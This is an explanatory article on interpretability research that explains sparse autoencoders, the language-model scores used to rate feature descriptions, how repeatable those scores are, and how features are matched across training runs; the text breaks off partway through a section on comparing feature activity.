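# Why explanation scores and reproducibility must be validated separately in interpretability

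## What is a unit, what is an explanation score, and what is replication?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out how the network produces its outputs. A modern language model contains too many of these numbers to understand at once, so researchers divide the network's activity into pieces and study them separately. A *unit* is any piece that a study describes by itself. It may be a single neuron, a pattern spread over many neurons, or a cluster of such patterns.

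A large network can yield millions of units, so language models now write many of the descriptions. One model reads passages that make a unit active and proposes a phrase for what they have in common. Another model uses the phrase to predict the unit's activity on other passages, and the unit's *explanation score* measures how accurate those predictions are. A high score shows that the description fits the unit. *Replication* means that the same unit turns up again when researchers repeat the work from a different random starting point, and it must be measured separately.

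### Neurons and their mixed meanings

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an *activation vector*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that holds the model's working state for that token. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of one *neuron*, which adds up its weighted inputs. In the simplest designs, the neuron passes on the total only if it is positive.

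Many neurons have no single meaning, even though they seem like the obvious units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate this neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it was not detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

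The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Many concepts can share neurons this way because, although a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

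In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. It uses one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, so training favours it.

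### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, researchers can search for those combinations with a small extra network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). They collect activation vectors from one place in a trained model and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few entries, called *features*, in a large learned dictionary.

In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector **h** with *d* numbers and computes

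$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}).$$

The result **z** is the *sparse code*. It has *F* numbers, one for each feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. A number above zero gives the strength with which that feature is active. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

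Here **d**ᵢ, the *i*-th column of the decoder matrix, is the *decoder direction* of feature *i*: the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The matrices and the offsets **b** start from random or partly random values, and training adjusts them to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(\mathbf{z}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, grows with the amount of activity in the code. A *TopK SAE* can omit the second term because it keeps only the *k* largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

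The researcher chooses the number of features *F*, called the SAE's *width*. Bricken and colleagues decomposed one layer of 512 neurons at widths from 512 to 131,072 and did most of their detailed analysis on one run with 4,096 features. When there are more features than neurons, many different codes could produce the same vector. Searching for a particular code is reasonable only because we also require that few features be active at once.

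Neither term of the SAE's training loss rewards features that are easy to put into words or that another SAE would also learn. Claims that trained features have these properties are therefore empirical, and each needs its own evidence.

### How language models describe and test units

The automated procedure dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. SAE features did better than neurons on similar tests, which was a large part of their appeal.

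Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAEs. They first run about 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description. Finally, they give a scoring model the description and a mix of passages, some of which activate the feature. In their worked example, the feature is active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the description is of words for directional movement, often a return or reversal. The scoring model has to pick out such phrases from unrelated ones, such as phrases about frozen pizzas. The *detection score* measures how well it distinguishes activating passages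 from the others. For other explanation scores, the model has to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token.

All of these scores measure how well a description predicts activity, however sensible it sounds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored features by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" sounds sensible but scored −0.11, slightly worse than no correlation. Another feature, described as responding to the letter W and to words beginning with it, scored 0.55.

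Clusters of features need a different test. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) grouped the features of a crosscoder into clusters of 3 to 25. (A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that can reconstruct several layers together.) A language model read descriptions of some members of a cluster and then had to choose which one of five other descriptions belonged to the same cluster. This tests a group instead of a single feature, but it is still a group that the researchers already have.

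### What each measurement asks

An explanation score measures how well a description predicts when a given unit is active. The researcher chooses the unit before the test, and the calculation compares the unit's recorded activity with the activity a reader of the description would expect. It uses no data from other runs, so the score would be the same whether every other run contained the unit or none did.

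Replication concerns an earlier step, whether another run would have produced the unit at all. A *run* is one complete training of an SAE, or of whatever else produces the units. To test for replication, researchers have to train again and search the new dictionary for a matching feature, usually one whose decoder direction is nearly the same as the original's. Gerasimov and colleagues define a feature's *reappearance probability* as the chance that another SAE, trained identically except for the random seed, contains a match for it.

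A feature may replicate under one kind of change between runs and not another, so researchers who report replication need to specify what changed. The mildest change is to the *seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a new seed changed only the SAE's initial weights; each SAE saw the same data in the same order. Researchers can also change the width. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) made both comparisons for a dictionary of 512 features. Of these, 470 (91.8%) had a match in a dictionary of the same width with another seed, but only 303 (59.2%) had matches in all of the larger dictionaries. The two comparisons used somewhat different matching procedures.

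The training text can vary too. *Dataset Sensitivity in Feature Matching*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that some features reflect the dataset more than the language model. The largest change is to the base model, the network whose activations the SAE decomposes. Decoder directions from two separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, so researchers often compare the passages on which features are active instead.

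A study can also repeat its scoring with a new sample of passages or a new scoring model and get the same number. This shows that the score is repeatable but doesn't test whether the unit recurs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a number can be perfectly repeatable and still justify only a weaker interpretation than the one people give it.

### Why people expected the two to go together

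The expectation is older than SAEs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the *universality hypothesis*, which holds that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. They suggested that if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and look for the same ones in every network. They had found curve-detecting neurons in four image models, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They also recognized that two features could be highly correlated and still differ in important ways, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies might.

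SAEs seemed to offer a way to fill in the table. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown directions, the network's "true" features, and they wanted a dictionary with an entry close to every one of them. If such a set of features exists and SAE training finds it, two SAEs trained on the same activations will have matching features. If the true features also correspond to things people have words for, good descriptions exist and the scores will be high. The score and replication would then rise together because both result from SAEs finding the true features.

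Early results supported this picture. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in the other model. The median correlation between the activity of a feature and its counterpart was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which an SAE of unlimited width would return. They regarded universality as possible evidence that features are "real", but stayed agnostic about whether networks are fundamentally composed of features. Anthropic's summary of the work for a wider public, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, reported both that features score higher than neurons for interpretability and that they are "largely universal between different models". The second claim is a generous reading of a median of 0.72,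 because half the features fell below it and the two models shared an architecture and a training set.

Much later practice relies on the same idea. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the common goal as a *canonical* set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose members can't be broken down further. They point out that methods for steering a model, or for making it unlearn something, already assume that the targeted features are well defined and stable. Paulo and Belrose also trace the hope to safety, because a complete list of a model's features might let someone check that the model will never lie. Such a list presupposes a single objective decomposition. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes weak universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge,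 and finds the strong form less well supported.

Even if the picture were right, an explanation score would be a poor test of it. True features that people can name would score well, but so could a unit that one run happened to produce and no other run would, as long as a description fits it.

### The four combinations

Suppose two people independently sort copies of the same library. Both make a shelf for cookery. The first person also puts all the books about ships and the sea together, while the second separates novels, histories and manuals, which scatters the sea books. The label "ships and the sea" is sensible and predicts very well which books are on the first person's shelf, but the second library has no such shelf. Both people also have a shelf of books too tall to fit anywhere else, and a visitor who reads only the titles cannot tell what those books have in common. Finally, each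 person has a shelf of leftovers with no theme, and the two leftover shelves hold different books.

SAE features can fall into the same four groups. The examples below that include numbers come from Paulo and Belrose, who compared two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Similarity is the cosine between paired features, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The scores are detection scores, measured on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so random guessing would give about 0.5.

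| Explanation score | Present in the other run? | In the library | Among SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Cookery | Adverbs of frequency such as "often": scores of 0.94 and 0.99 in the two runs, similarity 0.97 |
| High | No | Ships and the sea | Abbreviated country name in US Supreme Court citations: score 0.865, similarity to its nearest partner 0.10 |
| Low | Yes | Books too tall for other shelves | Possibly features that people have no words for, or that are easier to describe by their effect on the output |
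| Low | No | Leftovers | "Punctuation marks": score 0.49, similarity to its partner 0.44 |

Paulo and Belrose chose the unmatched pairs to show a good description in one run beside a poor one in the other. The examples prove that these combinations occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Units with low scores and good replication are the hardest group to document, because researchers seldom look for units they cannot describe. There are reasons to expect that such units exist. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might represent a concept that people do not understand or have no words for, and Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept does not require a natural human description. The scoring procedure can also produce a low score. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token passages to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. They also report a feature in Gemma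 2 9B that clearly makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. This example shows that a unit with a clear effect can score low, but they did not look for the feature in a second run, so whether it would replicate is unknown.

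## What does an explanation score measure, and is the score itself repeatable?

A detection score of 0.6, like that of the reputation feature in Gemma 2 9B, means little unless we know what guessing would score and how the researchers chose the test passages. Both depend on the scoring method, and the main methods are simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. In each, a language model called the *judge* receives a description and some text, and the researchers compare the judge's answers with the unit's recorded activity.

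### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the oldest of the four, and the one OpenAI used on the neurons of GPT-2. The judge reads the description and a passage, and predicts how strongly the unit is active on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ is the prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}},$$

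where the bars denote averages over all the tokens in the test. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion. Chance gives 0, and a negative score means that the judge tends to predict high values where the real ones are low.

An explanation's score depends heavily on the passages used to test it. Most units are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that OpenAI therefore also tested its descriptions on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated the neuron most, and that these "top-and-random" scores were higher. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean only that the description accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the passages that activate it most.

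Detection replaces the token-by-token prediction with a yes-or-no question about a whole passage. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, the judge receives five shuffled passages at a time and marks each one as activating or not. The full test for a feature uses 100 passages that activate it (ten from each decile of its activation distribution) and 100 that don't.

Suppose, with invented counts, that the judge says yes to 82 of the activating passages and to 10 of the silent ones. It is right about 82% of the first group and 90% of the second, so

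$$\text{detection score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{82}{100}+\tfrac{90}{100}\right) = 0.86.$$

Guessing gives an average of 0.5. When the answers are all yes or no, this average equals the AUC that some papers report, which is the chance that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one, with ties counted as half. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.51 with random feature descriptions and about 0.74 with the real ones.

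The equal split makes the score easy to read, but the score doesn't reflect how rare most features are. If the feature in the example were active in one passage out of 1,000, the same judge would correctly flag 820 passages in a million and wrongly flag 99,900. Fewer than 1% of the flagged passages would activate the feature, but the detection score would still be 0.86.

Fuzzing, like simulation, tests an explanation on individual tokens, but it takes less compute. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether all the marked tokens fit the description. The researchers mark the tokens that activate the feature in some passages and the wrong tokens in others. The scoring is the same as for detection, and chance is again 0.5.

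These methods can give the same description very different scores. One feature in Gemma 2 9B was active mostly on the word "is" and was described as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge recognized a marked "is" as such a verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because it contains too little information about the passages in which the feature is active. Another feature's description, web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could tell a marked web address from other marked text, but it couldn't predict which parts of the address would activate the feature. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and only 0.44 for detection.

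### Purity and related measures

The first three methods ask the judge to predict activity. For purity, which comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, the judge only rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. The researchers discard the 1s, sort the remaining passages by the unit's activation, and check whether the passages rated 2 come first. The score is the *average precision*,

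$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where, after the first $j$ passages in the sorted list, $p_j$ is the share of them that express the concept and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages found so far. If the sorted list runs concept, concept, other, concept, other, the precision at the three concept passages is 1, 1 and ¾, and the purity is their average, 0.92. Purity has no fixed chance level. A random order scores roughly the share of concept passages in the list, which is 0.6 for a long list with this mix, so two purity scores are comparable only if the mixes are similar.

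A high simulation score does not guarantee a high purity score. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of existing descriptions of units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the highest simulation scores, and these had lower purity than the average for the whole sample. A unit that responds to several unrelated things can score well on simulation if its description covers the main one, but the others lower its purity.

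The same paper uses two further measures of activity. *Responsiveness* uses the purity ratings to measure how reliably concept passages activate the unit more than other passages do. *Clarity* makes the same comparison with new passages that a language model writes from the description. In one example from Puri and colleagues, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was described simply as "belt". Its purity and responsiveness were high, but its clarity was low because newly written text about belts did not activate it.

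### Why no such score can register a return

Let $a_u(x)$ be the activity of unit $u$ on passage $x$, let $D$ be the description, and let $J$ be the judge's answer. All four scores then have the form

$$\text{score}(u) = M\big(J(D,x_1),\ldots,J(D,x_n);\; a_u(x_1),\ldots,a_u(x_n)\big),$$

where $M$ is a correlation, a proportion of correct answers or an average precision. The description belongs to the same unit too, because a language model wrote it from passages that activated $u$.

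An SAE from a second run has its own activity functions, and the score's formula includes none of them. A better judge or a larger sample makes the score more accurate but doesn't add those functions to the formula.

Scores based on a unit's effects can reveal more about what it does, but they still test one unit from one run. OpenAI's *ablation scoring*, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, replaces a neuron's real activations with the judge's predictions and measures how much the network's output changes. The score compares this change with the one caused by using the neuron's average activation everywhere. The *intervention scoring* of Paulo and colleagues alters a feature's activity while the model writes, then measures how much the resulting text raises the probability that a language model assigns to the feature's description.

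An early OpenAI experiment showed that random directions can be adjusted to score highly. The researchers started with random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL, had a language model describe each one, adjusted the direction so that its activity better matched the judge's predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's own neurons. The procedure fits each direction to a description, and a different random start could lead to a different direction with an equally good score.

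### Passages that fit the description but leave the unit silent

A description can also be too broad without losing much of its score. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open scoring tools, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every activating passage, but it also covers phrases such as "bus stop", where the feature is inactive. The test can only expose this error with passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. A random sample will rarely include any, so the judge will correctly classify nearly all the random passages as inactive, and the broad description will score about as well as the exact one.

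Suppose the researchers in the invented example replace the 100 random silent passages with 100 near misses, and the judge wrongly answers yes for 60 of them. The score falls from 0.86 to 0.61, although the feature, description and judge are the same. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding near misses among passages that activate features with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which many descriptions were too vague to tell such features apart.

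Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if researchers draw all the test passages at random, a rare feature may not activate on any of them. In that extreme case, a judge that always predicts no activation gets a perfect score with any description. Tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages avoid this, but the non-activating ones can still be too easy to tell apart from the others.

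A more exact description would solve the "stop" problem, but it would not help if a feature responds to some passages and ignores others that seem the same to readers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

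They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples, or that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had explanation scores of at least 0.9. Most were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24.

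The low sensitivity comes mostly from the features themselves, rather than from poor imitations by the language model. Tian and colleagues asked people to compare new passages with a feature's real examples, without telling them where the passages came from. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% of the passages that did activate it. The 6% figure applies only to the features that passed the filter, and the sensitivity of the other four-fifths is unknown.

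Detection misses the problem because passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature can appear only among the non-activating passages, and random sampling seldom selects them.

### Does the same feature get the same score twice?

Even for its narrow purpose, a score is useful only if repeating the test gives a similar result. The most thorough check is by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored features from SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, with all four methods. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and varied one part of the procedure at a time:

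- the *corpus* from which the passages came: the Pile (a general collection on which the SAEs had been trained), the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code;
- the *draw*, meaning which ten passages they picked at random from the 100 that activated the feature most, repeated five times;
- the *explainer*, the language model that wrote the description: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, with three *paraphrases* of each description.

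Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. To measure repeatability, they used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC),

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score as conditions change. If every feature keeps the same score under all conditions, the ICC is 1. If a feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features do, the ICC is about 0, and estimates can be slightly negative. By the usual convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

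| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

*ICC for Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B, from van der Ben and colleagues.*

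Simulation and detection scores changed little when a description was reworded, but a great deal when different passages were chosen, even from the same corpus. For simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw of passages barely predicted its score on the next.

Many researchers use scores to choose which features to study closely, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten top-scoring features on different draws. They divided the overlap by the overlap expected from two random selections. With simulation, the overlap was 0.82 times chance on Pythia-160M and 0.97 on Apertus-8B. With detection, it was 2.09 and 0.99. Fuzzing had the highest overlap, at 6.19 and 4.52, but that is still only two or three shared features out of ten. When only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten features by detection on Pythia-160M stayed the same.

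A feature's simulation score can vary widely between draws even when its description barely changes, so a stable description doesn't show that the score is reliable. On all five draws, the explainer described feature 2208 in the Pythia-160M SAE as algebraic equations and variable assignments, or in very similar words. Its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

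The results for different corpora are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code and in an encyclopedia. For one Pythia-160M feature, the Pile produced a description about bacterial species and infection (simulation score 0.874), while code produced one about computer viruses (0.793). Each description fit the text it came from, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading idea of the feature. But such differences in behavior can't easily explain why scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text.

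Papers often use average scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. When van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs, the design accounted for far less variance than the four procedural choices combined. In their detailed breakdown for simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounts for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38% and the design for 2%. These shares leave out the differences between features, since the five sources listed add up to about 100%. A small advantage on one corpus and one draw is therefore weak evidence that one design is better, though the result does not prove that the designs are equally good.

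### How much of this is noise from small tests?

Each detection score used only ten activating and ten silent passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. On the Pythia-160M draws, the average detection score was about 0.62, and the standard deviation across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, or roughly one answer. If the judge had a 62% chance of being right on each of 20 independent passages, luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.11. A test this coarse could hardly detect lasting differences between features, even if they existed. With the 200 passages that Paulo and colleagues used, luck could produce a standard deviation of only up to about 0.03.

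Simulation has a similar problem. The paper defines it as a correlation over tokens, but with the published prompt, the judge gives only one number per text. If each score is a correlation over 10 to 20 texts, scores from unrelated predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.33. The actual spread across features within a draw was 0.21 to 0.35.

Small samples alone don't explain why the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.124 on one draw to 0.522 on another. Independent errors would largely cancel out when averaged over more than 200 features, so something about each draw must have moved most of the scores together. Across the five draws, Apertus-8B had nearly the same averages in the same order. The paper gives no cause, but a shared random seed may have selected passages from the same positions in every feature's list.

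This shift lowers the ICC, because the version used for draws counts any change in a feature's score as instability, even if all the other features move with it. The shared shift accounts for about two-fifths of the total variance in these simulation scores, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. It also explains part of the swing in feature 2208, whose score fell by 0.91 between its best and worst draws while the average for all features fell by 0.40. But a uniform shift would leave the ranking of features unchanged, and the near-chance overlap among the top ten shows that the ranking changed too.

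The poor results for fuzzing may reflect a weak version of the test rather than a flaw in the method. Fuzzing's average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in both models, barely above guessing, so there was little signal to repeat. In the larger tests by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than simulation or detection did, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

The high ICCs for paraphrases are limited evidence that scores are repeatable, because the experiment used the same test passages for every wording. A feature that happened to get easy passages could score consistently high because it was tested on them each time.

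The study therefore gives good reason not to select individual features by a single score from 10 or 20 passages. It did not test scores from 200 passages, so it does not show that they are equally unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring the same features on several draws and being cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap among top features is less than twice what chance would produce. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the explainer, the number of draws, and the number of examples and how they were selected.

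### Should every feature count equally?

Averages over a whole dictionary are usually steadier than individual scores. But a plain average gives a feature that is barely used the same weight as one that is strongly active on a great deal of text. Zhang and Wang argue that this conceals a weakness in the most heavily used features. They define the *dominance* of feature $i$ on input $x$ as its share of all feature activity,

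$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation. They then average this over inputs, sort the features into four equal groups by dominance, and score each group separately.

They also score descriptions by ranking rather than detection. The judge reads a description and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and must order the passages by how strongly the feature activates on them. The score is the fraction of trials in which the whole order is right, and guessing scores about 17%. Ranking can catch errors that a yes-or-no test misses. For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang wrote false descriptions that swapped the medium and high levels but were right about when the feature was active at all. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22.

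Across more than 600 SAEs, judges ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but statistically clear, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it. It persisted when the researchers matched features by how often they were active, and when they used different explainers and judges on a smaller set of SAEs. A plain average over all features would be 63.5%, less than two points above the figure for the dominant group.

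The gap depends on the SAE's design. It was 5.1 points for TopK SAEs and 5.9 for the closely related BatchTopK design, which limits the number of active features over a whole batch of inputs. Two other designs showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, which was not statistically significant. For a TopK SAE, the average score therefore gives too favourable a picture of the features that account for most of its activity. Those features may not be the ones that matter most to the language model, because dominance measures a feature's share of the SAE's code, not its effect on the model's output.

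## How is it decided that two runs found the same unit?

An SAE's feature numbers are meaningful only within the run that produced them. Feature 2208 in one SAE has no more to do with feature 2208 in another than with any other feature. Paulo and Belrose show why by shuffling the features of a trained SAE, moving each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction together. The shuffled SAE reconstructs every input exactly as before, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Yet comparing the two SAEs number by number would find almost nothing in common. Researchers therefore have to pair up features before counting how many two runs share, and the count depends partly on how they pair them.

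### Comparing directions

Most studies pair features by their decoder directions. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in run A and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ in run B, their cosine similarity is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|}.$$

The usual threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which Gerasimov and colleagues took from earlier work by Leask and colleagues. This is looser than it sounds, because two directions at that threshold are about 46 degrees apart and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. A feature in run B can also match features in runs A and C that don't match each other. If both matches are at exactly 0.7, the features in A and C could be at right angles.

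Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities mostly fall into two groups, one high and one low, so the exact threshold matters less than it would if many pairs had similarities near 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one lowers the share of stable features for every SAE design but does not change their ranking.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

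Here are invented cosine similarities for two runs with three features each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

In *nearest-neighbour matching*, each feature in run A takes the most similar feature in run B, whether or not another feature has already taken it. The similarity of feature $i$ to its partner is

$$m_i = \max_j c_{ij}.$$

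The best match for A1 is B1, at 0.95, while the best match for both A2 and A3 is B2, at 0.71 and 0.74. All three similarities are at least 0.7, so all three features count as shared. The result depends on which run we start from. If we start from run B, the best match for B3 is A2, at only 0.66, so two of the three features count as shared. Some papers report the average of the $m_i$, the *mean maximum cosine similarity*, which is 0.80 here starting from A and 0.78 starting from B.

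*One-to-one matching* allows each feature only one partner. It chooses the pairing $\pi$ that makes the total similarity

$$\sum_i c_{i\,\pi(i)}$$

as large as possible. Because A2 and A3 can't both have B2, the best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. The similarities are 0.95, 0.66 and 0.74, so two of the three features count as shared, and the mean is 0.78.

The standard way to find the best pairing is the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their position paper, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor for two dictionaries of 65,536 features. They summarize the result as the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient*,

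$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F} |c_{i\,\pi(i)}|.$$

This is 0.78 in the example. The absolute value comes from a branch of mathematics in which a direction and its opposite are interchangeable. SAE feature activations are never negative, so opposite directions are not equivalent there, and Paulo and Belrose keep the sign, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. PW-MCC is also an average, so it cannot replace a count. A value of 0.78 could mean that every feature has a partner at 0.78, or that 70% have perfect partners and the rest have partners at about 0.27.

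The two matching rules give nearly the same answer on real dictionaries of equal width. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by either rule were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose found that the choice of rule hardly changed the fraction of shared features, because the one-to-one rule usually pairs a feature with its nearest neighbour. Conflicts like the one over B2 are evidently rare. Paulo and Belrose's own definition of a shared feature is stricter, because it requires matching by decoder directions and matching by encoder weights to give the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

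Nearest-neighbour matching is cheap enough to repeat over many runs, which makes it possible to estimate each feature's reappearance probability. Gerasimov and colleagues compare one run with $N$ others and calculate

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}^{(k)}_j\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a match and 0 if it doesn't. They call a feature stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment $N$ is 95, so a stable feature has matches in at least 91 other runs and an unstable one in at most four. Studies with fewer runs make much rougher distinctions. If a study has only two other runs and calls a feature stable when both contain a match, a feature with a true probability of one half will pass a quarter of the time.

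### Same direction, different behaviour

Researchers can also run both SAEs on the same text and compare when their features are active, as Bricken and colleagues did for their two small transformers. A common measure is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j'^2]}},$$

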